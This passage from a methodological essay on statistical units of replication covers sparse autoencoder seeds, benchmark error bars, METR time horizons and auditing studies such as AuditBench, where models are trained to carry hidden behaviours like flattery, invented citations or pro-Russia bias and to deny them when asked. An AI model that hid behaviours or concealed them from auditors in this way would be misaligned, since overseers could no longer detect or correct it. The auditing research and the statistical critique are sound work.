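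### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can learn different features. Three studies measured how many features recur across runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features one to one between pairs of runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in seed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares runs with different seeds at three sizes.

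| Source | Features per autoencoder | Share that recur in another run |
|---|---|---|
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

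The percentages depend on the matching rule. An autoencoder has one set of weights that detects each feature and another that writes it back into the activations. Paulo and Belrose required a close match on both, while Gerasimov and colleagues used only the second set and allowed several features to match the same partner. Within each study that varied the size, larger autoencoders agreed less. The autoencoder in the third row could also use 64 features at a time instead of 32. This may account for some of the drop, since Paulo and Belrose found that raising this number reduces agreement. Longer training increased agreement.

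An average recurrence rate of 75% could mean that every feature has a 75% chance of recurring, or that three quarters of features always recur and the rest never do. With 96 runs, Gerasimov and colleagues could distinguish these cases, and their data are much closer to the second. The nine Pythia runs of Paulo and Belrose show a similar split. If every feature had a 42% chance of recurring in each other run, about 1% would be missing from all eight, but about 35% were.

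Suppose a researcher compares two ways of training autoencoders by training one autoencoder each way and rating how easy 1,000 features from each are to interpret. The features in one autoencoder come from the same starting weights and are trained together, with each fitting what the others leave unexplained. Another seed would replace many of them at once. The unit of replication for comparing the training methods is therefore the training run, and the researcher has only one per method.

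If 1% of the variance in ratings lies between runs, 1,000 features from one run carry as much information about the training method as 91 independent features, and adding more features from that run can never raise this number above 100. Taking 200 features from each of five runs would raise it to about 334. With only one run per method, the researcher cannot estimate how much of the variance lies between runs.

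Two runs can learn different features and still get the same average rating, so low agreement between features does not prove that this share is large. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing features that recur in nearly every run damaged the reconstruction of activations and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many features that almost never recur. The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the runs seem to divide up one region in different ways. Reconstruction quality may therefore depend little on the seed, while claims that a model has a particular feature, or counts of features of some kind, depend on it much more. In both this study and Paulo and Belrose's, features that recur across seeds had better-scoring descriptions on average, but Paulo and Belrose also found that many features without a match were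 easy to interpret. A convincing description is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that a feature would recur.

Features are valid units when the claim is about one trained autoencoder. A researcher comparing two ways of labelling the features of a public autoencoder can treat 1,000 randomly chosen features as 1,000 inputs, as long as the conclusion is only about that autoencoder. Using many public autoencoders does not always add seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so a comparison on that collection can cover many layers and sizes but only one seed.

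### Claims about other models

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when a finding about one model's internals should hold in another. The paper is unrelated to Cronbach and Brennan's generalizability theory. Trott treats the models in a study as a sample from a population that researchers rarely define, and points out that a mechanism can be the same in two models in some respects but not others. It may perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, occupy the same layers, connect to the same components, or correspond to a similar region of the weights.

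As a test case, Trott looked for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that attend to the immediately preceding token. The study used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps across seeds and model sizes. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Whether a result replicates across seeds therefore depends on the specific claim, such as when a type of head forms or in which layer.

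One objection is that automated tools will soon make such generalizations unnecessary, because researchers can analyse each new model directly. Trott replies that describing how models resemble one another would still require a theory. A more practical reply for comparisons of methods is that researchers still have to choose a tool before seeing how well it works on a new model.

Trott also found that the heads appeared earlier and became stronger in larger models, with very small p-values. The regressions use 36 training runs, but from only four sizes of one model family trained on the same data, so the result is mainly about Pythia models. Trott used another regression to examine which pairs of runs have the most similar training histories. The 36 runs form 630 pairs, and an ordinary regression treats every pair as independent even though each run appears in 35 of them.

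Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, show how much this kind of error can matter. They tested whether a tool built in one model works in another. For each pair of models, they fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's and used it to transfer the tool. One tool is a direction that picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. They measured recovery, the transferred tool's accuracy gain as a percentage of the gain from a tool built in the second model.

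Eleven models form 110 ordered pairs, and each model appears in 20 of them. A model whose activations are hard to map can therefore lower many results at once. Armstrong and colleagues calculated bootstrap intervals in two ways. The first resamples pairs as if they were independent. The second resamples models and weights each pair by how often its two models were drawn.

| Test questions | Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery | 95% interval, resampling pairs | 95% interval, resampling models |
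|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | General questions | 16% | 2 to 30 | −23 to 46 |
| ARC (science) | General questions and task prompts | 88% | 81 to 93 | 66 to 101 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | General questions | 77% | 73 to 80 | 69 to 85 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | General questions and task prompts | 98% | 98 to 99 | 97 to 100 |

In the first row, the interval from resampling pairs suggests that the tool carries over to some extent. The interval from resampling models is about 2.5 times as wide and leaves open whether the tool helps at all. The difference in width corresponds to a design effect of about 6. Two models were unsuitable as targets on ARC, so there were 90 pairs, which carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. In the other rows, the effect is so large that the wider interval does not change the conclusion.

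Armstrong and colleagues use the wider intervals throughout, which is right for a claim about other models. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because nine of the 11 models come from three families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) and the bootstrap treats models from the same family as independent. Resampling families instead would leave only five units, too few for a reliable interval. Adding a twelfth model would provide 22 more pairs but only one more unit of replication.

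## Comparing auditing tools on models with planted behaviours

Studies of auditing tools, which help an investigator uncover a model's hidden behaviour, have the same shortage of independent models. To score a tool, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know, so they train some, called model organisms, to have a chosen behaviour. Each one takes work to make, but researchers can audit it repeatedly, so a study can collect thousands of audits from a few dozen models.

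### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour. Transcript distillation trains the model on conversations that display the behaviour, while synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on invented documents that describe the behaviour.

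Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so a second stage trained them not to. This stage used either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers with the confession edited out, or Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining this choice with the earlier one gives four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

The investigator is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens and then submits ten guesses, and a further model judges whether any of them is right. The default agent can only chat. Twelve other configurations each add one tool:

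- Black-box tools change how the agent prompts the target, for example by writing the first words of its answer.
- White-box tools read or alter the target's activations. They include sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words.
- Scaffolded tools have a helper model write many varied prompts and return all the target's responses at once.

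Each configuration ran 16 times on each model, so there are 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in all. Scaffolded tools did best overall.

### Four candidates for the unit

| Unit | Number | What a comparison of two tools can be about |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 896 per tool | These 56 models |
| Model | 56 | New copies of these models, trained in the same ways |
| Behaviour | 14 | Other behaviours of similar kinds, planted in the same ways in Llama 3.3 70B |
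| Base model | 1 | No claim about other base models |

The run is the right unit for a question about a single model. One of the 56 models was trained on documents, then with SFT, to be sceptical of AI regulation. The default agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and an agent with sparse autoencoders did so in 8 of 16. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.016. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case study from hundreds of combinations of tool and model, and they had tuned the tool's filter on 12 models that included this one. The result is therefore stronger evidence that sparse autoencoders can help than that they usually help. An agent with activation oracles identified the same behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, which is much harder to attribute to selection.

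Repeated runs also hold some things fixed. Several white-box tools return the same stored analysis of 50 prompts every time the agent calls them, so 16 runs measure how much the agent's response to one analysis varies. An analysis of other prompts might be more or less useful.

Using the model as the unit gives 56 replicates, but each group of four shares a behaviour. Within each group, the SFT and KTO versions also share the training that planted the behaviour. A tool that suits a behaviour will tend to do well on several of its four models. This matters for claims about other behaviours, but not for claims about retrained copies of the same models.

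Auditors usually need the claim about other behaviours, because they don't know in advance which hidden behaviours a new model might have. The unit of replication is then the behaviour, which gives a sample of 14. The effective sample is slightly smaller, since flattery, deferring to users and encouraging emotional attachment are related.

The comparison has only one replicate at the level of the base model, which Sheshadri and colleagues list as a limitation. They also released versions of the models built on Qwen 3 14B. Two base models are too few to estimate how much the gap between tools varies from one base model to another, but adding the second could show whether a ranking reverses.

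Some released models may not be usable units. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a preregistered check of 13 of the Qwen models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% interval for its lead over ordinary Qwen had to be above 20 percentage points. Seven passed. A model that hardly shows its behaviour gives every tool a low score, so it is of little use for comparing tools. Excluding such models is sound if the check comes first and does not use the tools' results, but the conclusion then covers only behaviours that appear often when triggered.

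The investigator is another facet with a single level, since Haiku is the only model used. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain text-completion tool, Haiku never used it, so the tool's score partly measures how often Haiku uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents become more capable.

### Petri transcripts against ordinary chat

Petri is an open-source auditing agent that turns short instructions into long test conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues first ran Petri on every model, then gave the investigator summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations. With these summaries, the investigator found the planted behaviour in 30.9% of runs, compared with 35.5% for the default agent. The calculation below uses only their published counts but does not appear in their paper.

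If all runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.332 × 0.668/896) = 0.022, or 2.2 points,

where 0.332 is the average success rate. The difference of −4.6 points is then 2.1 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.04. By the usual standard, Petri transcripts make the investigator worse.

Each behaviour accounts for 64 of the runs with each tool. On one behaviour, the investigator succeeded in 41 runs with Petri and 17 without, a gain of 37.5 points. On another, it succeeded in 37 with Petri and 60 without, a loss of 35.9 points. These two differences and the overall mean of −4.6 points set a lower limit on the standard deviation across behaviours. It is smallest if the other 12 differences are all equal, which makes each −5.5 points. The squared distances from the mean then add up to about 2,760. Dividing by 13 and taking the square root gives a minimum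 standard deviation of 14.6 points.

With 14 behaviours, the standard error is therefore at least 14.6/√14, or 3.9 points. The t-statistic is at most 1.2 in absolute value, below the 2.16 needed for significance with 13 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval is at least as wide as −13 to 4 points, so Petri transcripts could plausibly help or harm on other behaviours. The design effect is at least 3, so the 896 runs per tool are equivalent to at most about 290 independent runs.

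Each of the two large differences is more than four standard errors from zero when calculated from its own runs, which would be very unlikely by chance even for the most extreme of 14 behaviours. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as the default agent, and half of them tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. This probably explains the differences, since these investigators can gain where Petri's conversations happen to bring out the behaviour and lose where a little more ordinary chat would have revealed it. Petri's default instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involve, so other instructions might also change the average.

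More runs per behaviour would help only a little. Chance variation between runs accounts for at most 69 of the 213 units of variance between behaviours, so the true standard deviation is at least about 12 points. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would stay above 3 points. Detecting a true difference of 5 points with 80% power would take about 70 behaviours at the current number of runs per behaviour, and more if the spread is above its minimum.

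Larger differences between tools are easier to establish. Sheshadri and colleagues published the first results in March 2026, in which the two best scaffolded tools succeeded in more than 50% of runs and the default agent in about 37%. With behaviours as units, a 13-point lead would be significant if the standard deviation of the differences across behaviours were below roughly 22 points. The best tools' advantage may therefore extend to other behaviours, but 14 behaviours are probably too few to rank tools that are only a few points apart.

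### Training method as a fixed facet

Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and SFT, but in 22.2% on those trained with transcripts and KTO. Most tools, including some white-box ones, helped on the easier group, but on the harder group nine of the twelve scored below the default agent and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

The count of nine out of 12 is weak evidence that tools do harm on hard models, because all 12 comparisons use the same default runs. If the default agent was lucky, every tool looks worse. If the tools made no difference, the default agent would be equally likely to take any of the 13 places in the ranking, so it would beat nine or more tools in 4 cases out of 13, or 31% of the time. The gain of 2.1 points is just as uninformative, because with 224 runs per tool, chance alone gives such a difference a standard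 error of up to 4 points. The results on this group provide no good evidence that any tool helps.

Treating training method as random and averaging over all four groups would give a result for an unknown population of training methods. The four methods are combinations of two deliberate choices, and an unwanted behaviour would not arise by accident in a commercial model in any of these ways. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which method best reproduces the difficulty of auditing future models. An average with equal weights is therefore relevant to few auditors, and a benchmark with more document-trained models would favour different tools.

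It is more informative to treat training method as fixed and report a separate difference between tools for each of the four, with behaviours as the units. For two tools, a logistic mixed model could use the formula

`success ~ tool * training + (1 + tool | behaviour) + (1 + tool | behaviour:training)`

The terms in brackets are random slopes for behaviours and for individual models, since each combination of behaviour and training method is one model. A reader who expects future models to resemble one of the four groups can use the estimate for that group.

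Even with separate estimates, each training method has only one implementation. In their March post, Sheshadri and colleagues argued that the effects of training method were consistent across behaviours and tools, and so probably reflected fundamental properties of the methods. Consistency across 14 behaviours is good evidence that no single behaviour explains the effects, but it cannot rule out a fault shared by every model trained the same way, and the team later found such a fault.

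On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been, so KTO models learned to add an imaginary user's reply after their own answers. Such replies appeared in 20% of 11,060 audit transcripts, and all but five of the affected transcripts came from KTO models. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. Models trained with transcripts and KTO were still the hardest to audit. But because one mistake had affected models across the KTO half of the benchmark, the 28 KTO models are closer to one replicate than to 28 for a claim about KTO in general.

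### Data order and training method

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant each of three harmless behaviours in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. The behaviours were repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in discussions of military topics. Three of the methods train a finished model on transcripts, on documents, or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO). Three more mix in an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh works the behaviour into the data for OLMo's original DPO stage, which is closer to how a real model might acquire it.

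Crossing behaviours, methods and base models gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the cake behaviour in OLMo with the training data in two other orders, and five more use regenerated data for the submarine behaviour, for a total of 61.

A tool may find a behaviour more easily because the model shows it more often. AuditBench does not control for this, so some of the differences it finds between training methods may come from how often the models show the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The models showed the cake behaviour on roughly 30% of relevant prompts, the Italian food behaviour on 12% and the submarine behaviour on 75%. The team then applied four white-box techniques, including activation oracles.

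Changing the order of the data barely changed the scores, but changing the training method often changed them greatly. The logit lens, for example, translates activations into the words they make more likely. For the OLMo submarine models, it gave relevant words an average probability of 0.03 with the integrated method and 0.69 with transcripts alone. Even so, the model trained with the integrated method mentioned submarines slightly more often, on 80% of military prompts compared with 75%.

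The order of the training methods, from easiest to hardest to interpret, was largely inconsistent across behaviours and sometimes changed with the base model. The two base models gave similar orders for Italian food but quite different ones for cakes. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and left it about the same in four, although earlier work had found that such mixing made behaviours harder to detect. The most regular pattern was that the integrated method scored lowest or second-lowest with activation oracles and steering.

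The ranking of the training methods also differed between techniques. If one technique does better on transcript-trained models than on document-trained ones and another does the reverse, the gap between the two techniques depends on the training method.

Repeating a training run with a new seed, a common way to add replicates, would replicate the wrong facet here. Suppose the gap between two tools varies with a standard deviation of 10 points between training methods and 2 points between data orders, and a researcher can train six models with the same behaviour. If all six use one method with different data orders, the standard error for a claim that covers other methods is √(100 + 4/6), or 10.0 points. If each uses a different method, it is √(104/6), or 4.2 points. The first design would also look much more precise than it is, because its six results would have a standard deviation of only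 about 2 points.

The error bars that Szablewski and colleagues report for single models do not cover this variation either. For activation oracles, the error bars come from repeated verdicts on the same trained model, and Szablewski and colleagues note that they ignore the dependence between verdicts. Such error bars can show that two particular models differ, but not that their training methods do. Only the cake behaviour in OLMo has several models per method.

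That behaviour was also generally hard to detect, whatever the training method. Scores near zero have little room to vary, so data order could have a larger effect on a behaviour that the techniques find more often. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge this and say they lacked the resources to repeat the other two behaviours. Reordering the data is also a smaller change than giving a sparse autoencoder a new seed, because every repeat started from the same trained model and used the same examples. When the researchers regenerated the submarine examples with a different procedure, the models became consistently harder to interpret and the ranking of the training methods changed, so the dataset may need its own replicates.

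Both base models have about a billion parameters, and the behaviours are much simpler than deception or deliberate underperformance. The size of these effects in large models is unknown, although AuditBench found that results depended strongly on training method at 70 billion parameters.

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing techniques on models made by several methods. Distillation, in which a clean model learns from the answers of a model that has the behaviour, is one method that takes little compute to add. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of cases for models distilled from trained ones and 41.1% for models trained directly. Apart from the integrated method, a training run took about half an hour on one graphics processor, so a run with a new method takes about as much compute as a run with a new data order. The extra work is in preparing the data and doing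 the trial runs needed to match how often the behaviour appears.

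## What machine-learning evaluation does in practice

Machine-learning researchers have debated the unit of replication since the 1990s, when the usual question was which of two learning algorithms did better on one dataset. Researchers commonly split the dataset at random into training and test examples, trained both algorithms, recorded the difference in accuracy, repeated this about 30 times and ran a t-test on the differences. Thomas Dietterich showed in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998) that this test produces far too many false positives, because the splits reuse the same examples and the 30 differences are therefore not independent. He recommended five rounds of splitting the data in half and training on each half in turn, so that the two training sets in a round do not overlap. For algorithms that can be trained only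 once, he recommended McNemar's test, which counts the test examples that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right. Its unit is the test example, so it leaves out variation between training sets.

Janez Demšar made the dataset the unit in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006). Each dataset contributes one difference in accuracy, however many examples or training runs lie behind it. To compare two algorithms, he recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the high ranks belong mostly to one algorithm. With five datasets, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so the test can't reach the 5% level even if one algorithm wins on all five. The test also gives a dataset of 100 examples the same weight as one of 100,000. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues addressed this in *Statistical comparison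 of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2017). Their model accounts for noise within each dataset and variation in the true differences between datasets, and it can estimate the probability that one algorithm will be better than the other on a new dataset.

Researchers who compare search engines have long treated their test topics (the information needs behind queries) as a sample from a wider set. Bodoff and Li (2007), in *Test Theory for Assessing IR Test Collections*, used generalizability theory to decide whether a planned collection needs more queries or more people to judge the results. Urbano, Marrero and Martín (2013), in *On the Measurement of Test Collection Reliability*, applied the theory to more than 40 existing collections and concluded that the usual 50 queries are too few even for a stable ranking of systems. They also found that estimates of how many queries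 are needed could vary by orders of magnitude, depending on which systems and queries were used to make them.

Deep learning models take a lot of computation to train, so researchers who can do only a few runs must decide what to vary between them. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, considered a researcher who tunes an algorithm once and then trains it k times. Because all k runs share the tuned settings, their scores have a correlation ρ, which multiplies the variance of their average by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ. This correlation is high if the researcher changes only the starting weights. Changing the data split and data order as well lowers it without extra computation. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this came closer to the ideal of retuning for every run, while using about 51 times less computation than retuning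 would.

Reinforcement learning papers often compared averages from a handful of runs per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) reran several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and showed that conclusions from a few runs were often unreliable. They recommended resampling the runs within each game to get a confidence interval. This treats the training run as a random facet and the game as a fixed one, so the interval applies only to those 26 games.

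### Error bars over questions

Most evaluations of language models involve no new training, so researchers usually use the questions as replicates. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger, unseen set and computes the standard error from the spread of the question scores. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, he clusters the standard error by group. Clustering makes the standard error more than three times as large on some popular benchmarks. Miller also recommends using paired differences between models on the same questions and averaging over repeated answers to each question.

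These standard errors don't account for variation from prompts, training runs or the choice of benchmark, so for probes A and B they would reflect uncertainty about other inputs from the same tasks but not about other tasks.

Wang separates two sources of error that Miller's approach combines. Prediction noise is the variation between a model's answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. The total variance is the sum of their variances. Averaging over repeated answers reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

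In paired comparisons of language models, Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. It was about one sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems. In that case, averaging over 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-answer value. Further answers would help much less, because averaging does not reduce data noise, which alone keeps the total at about a sixth or more of that value. The balance also depends on the temperature. On a test of code reasoning, data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

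Some published error bars include only one of the two sources of noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on repeated runs of the same tasks, which leaves out data noise. Graphs of a model's score during training also leave out data noise, since every point comes from the same questions.

Readers who have only the published accuracies can use Wang's rule of thumb that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is roughly the standard error of one model's accuracy. On 500 questions with an accuracy near 50%, this standard error is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.4 points is not significant.

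This approach still assumes that noise is independent across questions. A training seed breaks that assumption because it can raise or lower scores on many questions together. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seeds, significant differences were more common than chance would produce on one question-answering benchmark and less common on another. Question-level error bars can therefore be too narrow for a claim about a training procedure, depending on the benchmark. Wang's results come only from tests whose questions have correct answers, and the analysis does not cluster related questions.

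### Thirty-question tests

The AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, has 30 questions a year and became a standard test of reasoning models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models on it with 20 evaluation seeds each in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). An evaluation seed controls the random choices a trained model makes while answering, so this experiment measures prediction noise. They found a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 percentage points on the benchmarks they tested.

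Such large swings occur mostly because the test has few questions. One extra correct answer out of 30 raises the score by 3.3 points. If a model answers questions independently with average accuracy p, the standard deviation of its score cannot exceed √(p(1 − p)/30), which is at most 9.1 points. Random variation in the answers alone therefore cannot produce a true standard deviation of 15 points, and that figure may be the gap between the best and worst seeds. In the later results that Hochlehnert and colleagues report for some 30 models, the standard deviations on the AIME never exceed 8.9 points and mostly lie between 3 and 7.

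They recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks, but this reduces only prediction noise. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, for example, averaged 28.7% on the 2024 questions, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds. The formula gives a total standard deviation of 8.3 points for a single run, so data noise accounts for √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points. Averaging over ten seeds reduces the prediction noise to 1.5 points, but the 6.7 points of data noise remain if the claim is about competition mathematics in general.

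The table compares R1-Distill-1.5B with four models that other teams trained from it with reinforcement learning. The leads and standard errors, in points, are calculated from the published means and standard deviations over ten seeds.

| Model | Lead on 2024 questions | Standard error | Lead on 2025 questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 2.1 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
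| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

These standard errors treat the questions as fixed. On that basis, DeepScaleR is clearly better on both sets, which agrees with Hochlehnert and colleagues, who concluded that it was the only variant with robust gains. Extending the claim to other questions requires an estimate of the paired data noise. If that noise is half the prediction noise of a single run, about the most that Wang typically found on MATH500, DeepScaleR's lead is 1.7 standard errors from zero on the 2024 questions, 2.0 on the 2025 questions and 2.6 on all 60. Adding the second year of questions strengthens the evidence more than running another ten seeds would.

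Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret FastCuRL's smaller gain on the 2025 questions as a sign of overfitting to the older ones. The two gains differ by 2.9 points with a standard error of 2.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Whether reinforcement learning in general helps such models is a question about training recipes, and the nine variants of R1-Distill-1.5B that Hochlehnert and colleagues compare come from only six projects.

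The choice of evaluation software may also affect scores. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation package and 17.7% with another, while a second model scored the same with both. Each figure averages only three seeds, so the 4.5-point gap is less than two standard errors from zero and may not be due to the software.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, resamples tasks as well as attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled humans. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.

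METR (2026), in a post on its modelling assumptions, describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with 1 to 20 similar tasks. To calculate the confidence interval, METR uses a bootstrap that draws families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The main unit of replication is the task family. Resampling whole families would already include the variation between their tasks and attempts, so the two extra steps probably make the interval slightly too wide. METR also weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 20 tasks gets about 4.5 times the weight of a family with one task, instead of 20 times.

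Treating attempts at the same task as independent would be a serious mistake here. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. At least two thirds of the variance in outcomes is therefore between tasks, so six attempts at one task provide no more information than about 1.4 independent ones.

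The resulting intervals are wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Adding long tasks narrows the intervals. Version 1.1 of METR's time horizons (METR, 2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update published in November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

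*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals are too wide to separate models that obviously differ in ability. Part of the problem is that METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, although the models attempt the same tasks. In version 1.1, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes (117 to 480) and OpenAI's earlier model o3 had one of 121 minutes (74 to 201). If the two estimates were independent, the difference would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero on a logarithmic scale. But a task suite that happens to favor one model probably favors the other too, which would make the estimates correlated. If the correlation is above about 0.6, the difference is significant. A bootstrap that draws the same task families for both models and computes the ratio of their horizons each time would show whether it is, without any new runs.

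When METR moved its evaluations from the software system Vivaria to another, Inspect, it compared results from the two. The time horizons measured with Inspect all fell within the intervals from Vivaria, but METR noted that those intervals include variation between tasks, which this comparison held constant. Paired t-tests across tasks were more sensitive and showed that two of five models had scored significantly higher under Vivaria.

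The intervals also leave out some sources of error. METR estimates that correcting for errors in the human completion times could lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. In the version 1.1 suite, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent horizons by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%. The best estimates of these effects are all smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is often a factor of two in each direction.

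Resampling can only represent tasks like those already in the suite. Version 1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. The new figure lies within the old interval, but METR points out that the interval describes the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, in which case the new suite also measures a slightly different quantity.

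### What papers report

METR's practice is unusual. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. *BetterBench* (Reuel et al., 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks and found that most did not report statistical significance. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and notes that two, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, report intervals that account for the sampling of items. None of the ten separates out the variance due to prompts, temperature or interactions.

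Repeated answers are more common. Hochlehnert and colleagues list how the developers of 21 open reasoning models had tested them on the AIME. Twelve models had at least ten answers per question, five had four or five, three had one, and the number for the remaining model is not given. Most of these developers therefore replicated answers, which are the easiest unit to replicate because they require no new questions, prompts or training.

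The surveys probably overstate how often published error bars suit their claims. Few surveys record the unit of replication, so a paper can count as having used statistics even if its interval treats repeated answers as independent. However, Messing's ten benchmarks are well known and the 21 models all belong to one line of research, so neither set of counts represents the whole field.

A paper can state its unit of inference in one sentence. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied why a model trained on narrow bad advice starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The paper uses the unique prompt cluster as its unit of inference because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. Where a finer unit would give a different result, Nadaf reports both.

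The choice of unit makes a large difference to the error bars. In one experiment, the trained models gave misaligned answers in 27.7% of 2,100 generations, with a 95% interval from 21.3 to 34.6%. Treating the generations as independent would give an interval from about 26 to 30%. The published interval implies a design effect of about 12, so the 2,100 generations carry as much information as roughly 170 independent ones. Nadaf also declines to compare rates from different sets of prompts, and states that every measurement comes from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so readers can see that the intervals cover other prompts but not other models.

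### Cost, fixed benchmarks and large effects

The most common defence of current practice is that more replication would take too much time and money. METR needs about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model, and new long tasks require skilled people to attempt them for many hours. Training a second copy of a large model is beyond most budgets. These constraints justify using few units of an expensive kind, provided that the claim is equally narrow, but they don't justify an error bar that ignores the units already in the data, because pairing, clustering and resampling by family all use existing scores. Researchers who already pay for 64 answers to each of 30 questions could even improve their design without spending more, by using some of that money for questions from another year's competition.

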